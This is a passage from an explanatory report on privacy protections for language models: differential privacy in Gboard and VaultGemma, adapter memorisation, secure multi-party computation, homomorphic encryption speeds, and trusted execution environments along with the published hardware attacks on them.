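
The attack weakens as the average covers more text. With 512 short sentences, it recovered a little over 40% of them, and with large enough averages it recovered almost nothing. Gboard averages updates from hundreds to thousands of phones in a round, so the attack is more worrying when a few hospitals fine-tune a model together. The full attack also needs a model design called parallel-residual, in which two parts of each layer run side by side, and it is less precise on other models. On texts of 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong, although Shrikanth and colleagues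 claim 100% precision.

Clipping the gradients (limiting their size) did not affect the attack. Adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, but a later attack may overcome this defense. DAGER also failed at every noise level until TIGER replaced its strict test with a gradual one.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Differentially private (DP) training sets a limit on privacy loss that also holds against future attacks. This limit covers the finished model, which secure aggregation does not protect.

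The system first clips each contribution. If g is one person's gradient, ‖g‖ its length and C the chosen limit, the clipped gradient is

g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C at 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays the same, so no one can move the sum by more than 1. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, and in the one-layer example the direction revealed the word. This helps explain why clipping alone didn't stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack.

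Next, the system adds random noise to the sum, in proportion to C. More contributions per round increase the sum but not the noise, so the noise is smaller relative to the sum.

Finally, the developer adds up the privacy loss over all rounds. The total epsilon falls if the noise is larger, training is shorter or each person takes part less often.

The unit of privacy depends on what the system clips. Clipping each training example separately protects individual examples, while clipping a phone's whole update, and accounting for every round the phone joins, can protect everything its user contributed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this user-level unit a natural fit for federated learning, because each person's data is already grouped on their device.

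### Epsilon in Google's keyboard

In February 2022 Google released a Spanish next-word model for Gboard, its first production model trained on user data with a formal DP guarantee. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, the guarantee covers all of a user's training examples together. Google stated its strength as ρ = 0.81 on a related scale called zCDP. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

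which gives an epsilon of about 9.4 when delta is 10⁻¹⁰.

In the talk abstract *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu calls an epsilon of 10 reasonable and 1 strong. At 9.4, the mathematical limit on what an attacker could learn about a user is weak by itself, although it covers everything the user contributed. A real attacker would struggle to come close to that limit with a model trained on so many people's data.

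Google has since extended the method in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), which presents twenty Gboard models with formal differential privacy (DP) guarantees. Google now requires DP for all new Gboard language models that it trains with federated learning. The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, doesn't assume that the server picks phones uniformly at random, which would be hard to arrange because phones constantly become available and unavailable.

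Simple statistics allow a much smaller epsilon. Google also looks for words that people often type but that are missing from its keyboard's vocabulary. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an epsilon of 0.315 for the list of new words in US English. At that level, one protected contribution can make a result at most about 37% more likely, apart from a tiny delta. The phones also apply local DP to the words they send.

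### What DP costs a language model

VaultGemma shows the trade-off of using DP for a general language model. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model with DP from the start, on its own servers and mostly on public kinds of text such as web pages, code and science articles. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence appeared in only about four steps. Using each sequence so rarely helps keep epsilon low even with fairly little noise.

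The guarantee covers a single sequence, a much smaller unit than Gboard's. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit, so the guarantee for a short document that appears seven times weakens to an epsilon of about 14. A person whose details appear on many web pages gets even weaker protection.

Delta is also roughly one divided by the number of sequences, well above what Near and Darais recommend. This matters less here because the noise used in VaultGemma's training doesn't have a failure mode in which a whole record is published.

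| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without DP | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The table probably overstates how much DP itself lowers performance, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method. But the large loss on TriviaQA makes sense, because a model can learn grammar from almost any text, while an obscure fact may appear in only a few sequences, and DP limits how much the model can learn from those few.

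Training with DP also clearly reduced memorization. The researchers gave several Gemma models the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether they produced the next 50. Every model trained without DP reproduced some passages, at least approximately, while VaultGemma, which was trained with DP, reproduced none.

### When a customised model remembers its user

Customised layers may make hidden states slightly harder to invert, but an adapter trained on a person's messages may reproduce them. An off-the-shelf model contains nothing about its user unless their text was already in its training data.

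Suppose one message contains "the gate code is 4417". Training makes "4417" more likely after "the gate code is", so anyone who can use the adapter can type those words and see what the model predicts next. If the original model is public, they can also compare its predictions with and without the adapter. Any text that the adapter makes much more likely was probably in the messages or resembles something that was.

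In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that adapters store specific information. They trained LoRA adapters for GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. They then asked the model to write articles on those topics and measured how many of its claims the real articles supported.

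| Adapter's training | Supported claims on the AI topics |
|---|---|
| Older Wikipedia articles only | 30.3% |
| With the new articles, no DP | 37.7% |
| With the new articles, epsilon 16 | 33.8% |
| With the new articles, epsilon 8 | 31.6% |

The rise from 30.3% to 37.7% suggests that the adapter learned facts from the new articles. These scores measure factual recall, so they don't show how often an adapter would repeat a private message word for word. At epsilon 8, most of the gain disappeared.

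DP is supposed to prevent a model from learning a fact that appears only once. Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with DP made up incorrect details in place of facts they hadn't learned. In a small human evaluation of the better articles, people judged that the sources supported 54% of claims when the model was trained without DP and 32% when it was trained at epsilon 16. A hospital that used DP to fine-tune a model for writing patient summaries might protect its records but get less reliable summaries.

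DP fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. As Sinha and colleagues point out, it doesn't erase anything the original model had already memorised. A model that a company calls private because of its DP fine-tuning could still repeat personal details from its initial training.

### Keeping an adapter or sharing it

The risk from an adapter depends mainly on where it goes. If it stays on the phone, its contents are exposed to roughly the same people and programs as the messages. But deleting a message doesn't remove what the adapter has already learned from it.

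Google used this distinction in *On-Device Personalization*, a system for Android. Google planned to run businesses' software in a sealed area of the phone and apply DP to whatever left that area. A companion document separates parameters that stay on the device from those that users share. For example, a film recommender might store on each person's phone a list of numbers describing their taste, which needs no noise while it stays there. The shared weights do need DP, and the guarantee has to hold even if the developer and all the other users pool what they know.

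The predictions of a local model can also reveal private data. Google therefore planned for On-Device Personalization to let the operating system display private results without passing them to the developer. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced that Google would retire On-Device Personalization and several other systems after low adoption. Any adapter trained on a user's messages still carries this risk. For example, an app that copies the adapter to a cloud backup uploads a record of those messages, unless it encrypts the file with a key only the user holds.

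Adding DP noise doesn't help much if one person wants to share a personal adapter. As with a prompt, enough noise to hide the person's data would also remove what makes the adapter useful to them. Protecting each message separately would preserve more of the person's style but wouldn't hide facts they mention often. DP works better when a company combines updates from many people into one shared adapter.

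### Training on encrypted uploads

Google's newest system for training Gboard models no longer keeps the raw data on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which decrypt it and do all the training. This would hardly count as federated learning under the older definition. Google's newer definition focuses on whether people control which programs can use their data and how those programs anonymise the results.

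In the old system, phones calculated gradients and sent them through secure aggregation. With considerable effort, an expert could inspect the software on the phone, but couldn't check what the server did. In the new system, each phone encrypts its data under an access policy that lists the exact programs allowed to process it. The phone uploads only if that policy and the software that manages the decryption keys both appear in a public log. Outsiders can read the training program there and check that it clips contributions and adds noise.

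The change also improves the models. The old system let each phone take part only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and had to work around the times when phones were available. The new system collects the uploads first, then spreads each phone's contributions as evenly and as far apart as possible, which gives a better model for the same epsilon. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models now train faster and reach higher accuracy with smaller epsilons. The models can also be larger because phones no longer train them.

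Restarting training after a crash can weaken privacy. In Daly and colleagues' example, the training program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. The system lets it restart only from round 200 or later. Otherwise, the operator could make it repeat earlier rounds with fresh noise and compare the results, much as someone could average the clinic's weekly counts.

### Google's provably private insights

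Google uses the same approach to learn how people use its AI features. The Recorder app on Pixel phones transcribes speech, and its developers want to know whether people record business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for answering such questions without showing Google the transcripts.

Only users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part. Their phones encrypt some of their transcripts and upload them. Inside a TEE, Gemma 3 4B assigns each transcript to a category. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds DP noise, and only these noisy totals leave the TEE.

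| Part of the system | What it protects | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the phone | The transcript in transit and in storage | The phone's own software |
| TEE | The transcript while Gemma reads it | The chip, its maker and the limits on indirect leaks |
| Public log and attestation | Against Google secretly running another program | That someone competent inspects the published code |
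| DP | Individuals represented in the totals | That the noise and the unit of privacy are right |

Gemma reads the transcripts in place of an employee or ordinary server program, but it provides no privacy itself. Developers can change its instructions often because the DP guarantee doesn't depend on them. If a developer instructed it to find transcripts that mention Anna Weber's pregnancy, the noise would hide whether the true count was zero or one.

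That protection requires each transcript to affect only its own category. Cheu and colleagues therefore reset Gemma completely after each upload. If one transcript could influence how Gemma classified later ones, it might change many counts, and noise designed to hide a single contribution would be too small.

The two descriptions of the system use different units of privacy. Lagzdin and Ramage give a user-level epsilon of 1 for their published example, while Cheu and colleagues write that the system currently treats each upload as a separate unit. Both could be right if each user contributes only one upload, but anyone who contributes more has a weaker guarantee than the published one.

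The claim that the system is "provably" private also has limits. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer doesn't collude with Google. They acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through encrypted file lengths, program timing or memory access patterns. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes the uploads on time. DP would still limit what the published totals reveal, but it wouldn't protect a transcript that leaked from the TEE.

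### Apple's noisy answers from each device

Apple has used differential privacy to learn about trends without uploading the underlying text, even in encrypted form. In April 2025 it described how it studies requests for Genmoji, the custom emojis that its AI features generate. Apple queries phones whose owners share analytics to check whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. Each phone sends a randomised reply, and the noise is large enough that hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

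For longer text, Apple generates artificial emails and sends text embeddings of them to participating devices. Each device compares these embeddings with a few of its owner's recent emails and selects the closest match. Apple uses DP to learn which artificial emails devices choose most often without learning which one any given device chose. It can then use the most frequently chosen emails to create more realistic test data for features such as email summaries.

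Like other uses of local DP, Apple's Genmoji method requires less trust in the server but many more participants. Apple can measure only the phrases or messages it thought to include. Google can use its system to ask new questions about a whole transcript, and the system adds noise only once, to the totals. But users have to let the transcript leave their phone and trust the TEE to keep it private.

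## Encrypted computation and attested hardware

Local differential privacy hides a prompt only by making the server's answer worse. Cryptography avoids this trade-off by letting the server compute the right answer, or a close approximation, from data it cannot read. Its main drawback is delay, which is still severe for large models. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) add little delay, but they decrypt the prompt on the server, inside an isolated area that should keep the operator out.

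### Splitting a number into secret shares

In secure multi-party computation, the device splits each private number into random-looking parts, called secret shares, and sends each one to a server run by a different organisation. Suppose the number is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so counting returns to 0 after 100. The device picks 80 at random as the first share. The second share is then 58, because 80 + 58 = 138, which is 37 modulo 101.

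A server that holds only the 80 learns nothing about the 37, no matter how much computing power it has. The other share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different secret.

The servers can still compute on their shares. To triple the secret, each one triples its own share. The first gets 240, which is 38 modulo 101, and the second gets 174, which is 73. The device adds 38 and 73 to get 111, or 10 modulo 101. This is correct because 3 × 37 is also 111. Real systems use a much larger modulus so that ordinary results don't wrap around.

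Much of a transformer's work has this form, because each layer multiplies hidden states by fixed weights. If the weights are public, each server can do these multiplications alone. But the attention step multiplies private numbers by each other. If the shares of x are x₁ and x₂ and those of y are y₁ and y₂, then

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Neither server can compute the two middle terms, because each term needs a share from both servers.

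The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The servers receive shares of all three in advance. They then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and secret. Since

xy = c + db + ea + de

each server can now calculate its own share of the product. For example, take x = 6, y = 7, a = 30 and b = 20, so that c is 95 modulo 101. The servers reveal 77 and 88. The four terms are 95, 25, 14 and 9, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101.

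Each such multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages and use up a triple. They can't reuse the random numbers because, as Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS*, hiding two private numbers with the same random number would reveal the difference between them.

### Non-linear functions and colluding servers

Transformers also need exponentials, division and comparisons. The share 80 doesn't reveal whether the secret is large or small, so even checking whether a number is above zero takes a special protocol. One approach converts the shares into shares of individual bits and processes them over many rounds of messages. Another, function secret sharing, gives each server a key for its half of the function. The servers exchange fewer messages, but the keys are large and each can be used only once.

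On an ordinary graphics card, most of the work of running a model is multiplying by the weights. In encrypted computation, the non-linear functions usually take the most work, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems. Many designers therefore replace these functions with simpler approximations, which can change the model's answers slightly.

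If the two servers collude, they can recover the secret by adding 80 and 58. They could do the same with every number in the prompt, and the user couldn't tell. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) argue that the servers' independence is hard to guarantee when they are all in one place or belong to one provider. They therefore treat servers connected over long distances as the realistic case, although the distance slows every round of messages.

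Some protocols avoid the problem by making the user's device one of the two parties, but the device then has to stay connected and do part of the computation. In Ma and colleagues' two-server design, the user also has to trust whoever prepares the random numbers and keys. If that party colluded with either server, the two could remove the masks and read the prompt.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

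Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, and the secret key stays on the device.

In a toy version, the secret key is 7 and arithmetic is again modulo 101. To encrypt 3, the device first multiplies it by 10, which leaves room for a small random error. It then picks a random number, 12, and an error, 1, and calculates 12 × 7 + 30 + 1 = 115, which is 14 modulo 101. It sends the pair (12, 14). To encrypt 4, it picks 5 as the random number and 1 as the error, and sends (5, 76).

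The server adds the two pairs to get (17, 90). The device decrypts this by calculating 90 − 17 × 7 = −29, which is 72 modulo 101. It then rounds 72 to the nearest ten and divides by 10 to get 7, the sum of the 3 and 4 that the server received only in encrypted form.

A real key is a long list of numbers, because anyone could guess a key with only 101 possible values. Without the errors, an attacker who knew some of the values that were encrypted could find the key with ordinary algebra.

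Most recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS. Its security rests on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve the ring learning with errors problem, which is roughly a large set of equations with small random errors. *Privacy-Preserving Text Classification on BERT Embeddings with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses settings for which the best known attack takes more than 2¹²⁸ operations. This guarantee is formal but conditional, since someone could still discover a better attack.

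### Why homomorphic encryption is slow

In the toy example, the errors grew from 1 to 2 after a single addition. In CKKS, an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026) get 13 multiplications between refreshes in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. On an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, one refresh takes 368 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

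Their system needs 1,072 refreshes to generate one token with GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Each refresh takes 368 milliseconds, so refreshes account for about 395 of the 544 seconds needed to generate a token.

CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so designers have to replace functions such as exponentials with polynomials. These approximations are accurate only within a chosen range, and a wider range needs a more complicated polynomial. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sample text to set the ranges for their system, Themis, and added safety margins because a new prompt might produce a number outside those ranges.

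The server also can't take shortcuts that depend on the data. To choose the next token, it has to process every entry in the vocabulary without learning which one was chosen. Huang and colleagues report that encrypted data can be thousands of times larger than the original numbers, and they estimate that the largest layer of BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model, would need 112 GB of graphics memory.

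### Measured speeds in 2026

Software has improved quickly. In 2025 the THOR system took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older data-centre card. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same encrypted method on the same type of card in 24.6 seconds. The table shows some of the fastest recent results. Except in the GPT-2 row, each time is for one pass over the input, which produces only the first token of a chatbot's reply.

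| Method | Model and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 cards | 21.6 seconds |
| Homomorphic, Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 4.9 seconds |
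| Homomorphic, Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, each generated token | One H100 | 544 seconds, after 4,630 for the prompt |
| Multi-party, Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 cards | 10.6 seconds, plus preparation |
| Multi-party, Ma and colleagues | BERT-base, 128 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 cards | 1.1 seconds, plus preparation |

Another homomorphic encryption system, Sylph, reportedly completes the Llama-3-8B task in 20 seconds on eight cards, slightly faster than You and colleagues' result. Fan and colleagues' system is slower, but they have published its code.

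The multi-party times exclude generating and sending the single-use keys and other random material that the computation needs. For 64 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues needed 160 GB of this material. Generating it took under 7 seconds, but sending it at 1 GB a second would take more than two and a half minutes. They also project that the BERT-base time would rise to 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a delay of only 4 milliseconds.

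Huang and colleagues assumed a more realistic network delay of 70 milliseconds. At 1 GB a second, they estimate that function secret sharing would take 34 seconds for BERT-Base, or 55 seconds including key preparation. At 70 MB a second, the total including preparation rises to 301 seconds. They estimate that homomorphic encryption on the same type of graphics card would take 149 seconds at either speed, because the server works alone. Which method is faster therefore depends on the network and on whether the servers can prepare the keys before the user needs them.

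Comparing published results is risky. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems was directly comparable. Most of the other pairs differed on points such as the threat model or how closely the systems preserved the original model. For 92 pairs, the papers left out details needed to judge. The largest model in their review run under conventional cryptography had 13 billion parameters and was run in 2024.

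### Checking Cunningham's estimates

In February 2026, Cunningham put the slowdown at 100 to 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, 8 to 50 times for multi-party computation and 2 to 3 times for TEEs. The first two figures look too low for current language models.

Without encryption, a modern GPU needs roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds for one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over a short prompt. Much of that time is spent reading about 16 GB of weights from memory. The 94.5 seconds reported by You and colleagues is therefore about 5,000 to 10,000 times slower. This is consistent with an earlier review, cited by Das and colleagues, that put the gap at about four orders of magnitude.

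The slowdown is greater for generating text. Cunningham's gaming card generates a token with Mistral 7B in about 26 milliseconds. Kanpak and Unat's 544 seconds is about 20,000 times as long, even though their model is roughly a sixtieth of the size and runs on a much more powerful card.

By the same calculation, Ma and colleagues' 10.6 seconds is about 500 to 1,000 times as long as unprotected computation takes, even though it excludes preparation and realistic network delays. Cunningham's source for multi-party computation is Fission, a hybrid system that assigns some work to separate evaluator machines, so the lower estimate may describe a different kind of design. Processing many requests together also narrows the gap in average processing time per request, though each user still has to wait.

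The estimate that TEEs make inference 2 to 3 times slower matches the result for *SecureInfer* (2025), the system Cunningham cites. *SecureInfer* keeps sensitive steps in a protected area of the main processor and sends the rest to an ordinary graphics card. It was 2.06 times slower than using the graphics card alone. Newer graphics cards have their own protected mode, which avoids most of the transfers between processor and card. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for typical language-model requests, so the estimate is too high for these cards.

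### Masking only the multiplications

A cheaper design uses cryptography only for the multiplications by the model's weights. In Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, the client adds a random mask r to a private list of numbers x and sends the sum to a server. The server multiplies it by a weight matrix M, and the client removes the mask from the result:

M(x + r) − Mr = Mx

Calculating Mr from scratch would be as much work as calculating Mx. *Maverick* therefore builds each mask from a few pieces of a precomputed table, so the client can find Mr with little computation. This makes the mask only pseudorandom, and privacy depends on another hard problem involving noisy equations. The client handles the non-linear steps itself, which takes very little work.

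This made a 72-billion-parameter model practical in a data centre. The trusted graphics card spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the preparation of the masks. But the two sides must exchange messages for every multiplication. Over the internet, with the 78-millisecond delay in Cunningham's tests, even one exchange for each of the model's 80 layers would add more than six seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted graphics card, such as one in a TEE, could instead offload most of its work to untrusted cards beside it.

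### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption hides the content of the prompt and the calculations, but not the fact that a user sent a request, when they sent it or how long it was. Fan and colleagues explicitly treat the prompt's length and the running time as public. Lee and colleagues describe their system more broadly, as preventing leakage of "any piece of information" during text classification, and Cunningham's comparison includes a similar claim.

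A device can hide the exact length by padding every prompt to the same size, but the server has to process the padding. Hiding the length of the reply also requires extra processing. Kanpak and Unat fix the number of tokens in advance, so the server's timing doesn't depend on the reply's content. With GPT-2 small, each unneeded token adds about nine minutes.

The user can also give away the answer after decrypting it. Someone who receives a diagnosis and immediately searches for a specialist tells the search company much of what the encryption hid. With CKKS, decrypted results also contain tiny errors that carry information about the secret key, so an app that sends those results back to the server could let the server recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this by never returning a decrypted result.

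Most of these guarantees also assume that the server follows the protocol. In Das and colleagues' review, 55 of the 62 systems made this assumption and only four defended against a malicious party. A malicious server could run a cheaper model without telling the user. It could also make the encrypted calculation return nonsense whenever a prompt mentions a particular disease, then learn about the prompt, without decrypting anything, by watching which users try again.

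To rule this out, the user needs evidence that the server did the agreed calculation. A zero-knowledge proof can provide it without revealing the private values. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic that takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one next-token prediction from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. Checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. *Maverick's* own checks are much faster, because the client tests randomly chosen combinations of the server's results.

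Ma and colleagues acknowledge that hiding prompts from the provider also makes abuse harder to detect. They suggest access controls, limits on the number of requests, and checks on the output where the user has agreed to reveal it.

### One request to a TEE

A TEE lets the server work on readable text at nearly normal speed. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. The protected software also creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
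2. The user's device asks for an attestation. The chip signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint and the new public key.
3. The device checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The device and the TEE use their keys to agree on a shared secret. The device encrypts the prompt with it, so the operator's other machines can pass the message along but can't read it.
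5. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply for the device. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the server's main memory.
6. The software deletes the prompt, the reply and the shared secret.

The signed statement has to include the public key. Otherwise the operator could show the device a genuine attestation, substitute its own key and read the prompt. The graphics card also needs protection and attestation, since it does most of the computation.

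Deletion is the hardest step to verify because no message from the server can prove that no copy of the prompt exists. An outsider can still inspect the published program to confirm that it erases the prompt and doesn't log it.

### Apple, Google and Meta's private clouds

Three companies have built consumer AI services on this pattern. Each offers to run models too large for a phone while preventing its own staff from reading the requests. The table is based on the designs the companies published at launch and in the following months.

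| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2024 | November 2025 | April 2025 |
| First uses | Apple Intelligence requests that need a larger model | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones | Message summaries and writing help in WhatsApp |
| Main hardware | Apple's own chips | Google's own AI chips, with AMD processors | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics cards |
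| Outside inspection | Software images, public log, some source code, test environment | Design paper and outside security review | Design paper, public log, outside security reviews |

All three route requests through relays run by other companies. The relays hide the user's IP address, which makes it harder for an insider to single out one person's requests.

Apple has given outsiders the most to examine. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software images for researchers to inspect. Researchers can also run a version of the software on their own Macs, and Apple offers up to a million dollars for the most serious flaws. However, Apple also makes the chips that sign the attestations, so a user who worries about Apple itself still has to rely on Apple's signature.

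Google is in a similar position with its own AI chips. It hired the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute before launch. The reviewers concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as an organisation decided to look at the data. They also found a timing leak in the relay that might identify a user under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk.

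Meta's attestations come from AMD and Nvidia, so Meta can't sign a false one itself. But a review by the security company Trail of Bits found that the attestation didn't cover some of the settings the protected machine loaded. A malicious operator could have used those settings to run its own code without changing the fingerprint, so the attestation would still have been valid. Meta fixed the flaw.

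### Attacks on protected memory

TEEs on ordinary servers keep most of their data in separate memory modules, and the processor encrypts what it stores there. To save time and space, current Intel and AMD server chips produce the same ciphertext whenever they encrypt the same data at the same address. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address, and in some cases work out what it is.

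In 2025 three research teams attacked server memory protections with a small circuit board fitted between the memory module and the server. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues used a board they built for about $50 to redirect memory accesses, defeating protections on Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory. In *WireTap*, Seto and colleagues only observed DDR4 traffic, but still extracted an Intel server's attestation key.

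Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to current DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and attacked AMD's protected virtual machines. They also showed how to undermine Nvidia's graphics card attestation, which depends partly on the processor beside the card. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE, and users' devices would then send their prompts to that computer.

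An attacker has to open the server and install the board, and *TEE.fail* also requires control of the server's operating system. This rules out most remote hackers, but the operator of a data centre has this access, and a dishonest employee or a government that seizes a machine might too.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical security and the processor's own protections reduce the risk. These replies are consistent with the companies' documentation but conflict with the common claim that users need not trust the cloud operator at all.

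The researchers did not attack Apple's servers. Apple says it photographs the hardware in detail during manufacture and fits the servers with tamper switches, which should make it harder to add such a board unnoticed. Users still depend on Apple to carry out those checks.

Some attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, published in January 2026 by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, lets someone who controls an AMD server's host software interfere with a protected virtual machine while it runs. AMD issued fixes. A software update can repair a flaw like this, but preventing the memory attacks would probably take new hardware or slower encryption.

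### Why attestation is weaker than a proof

An attestation's signature shows that someone used a certain key. Concluding that the approved software is running safely also requires assuming that the manufacturer has protected the key, the chip isolates the program as designed, and the program handles the data properly. An attacker who has stolen the key can produce a false attestation that looks exactly like a true one.

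A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a server did the stated calculation, without trusting the server's hardware. A server that did a different calculation could produce a convincing proof only by breaking the proof system or by extraordinary luck. The proof shows only that the calculation was correct, so the server may still have read the prompt. Homomorphic encryption keeps the prompt secret even if the operator opens the server and copies its memory, because the key never leaves the user's device.
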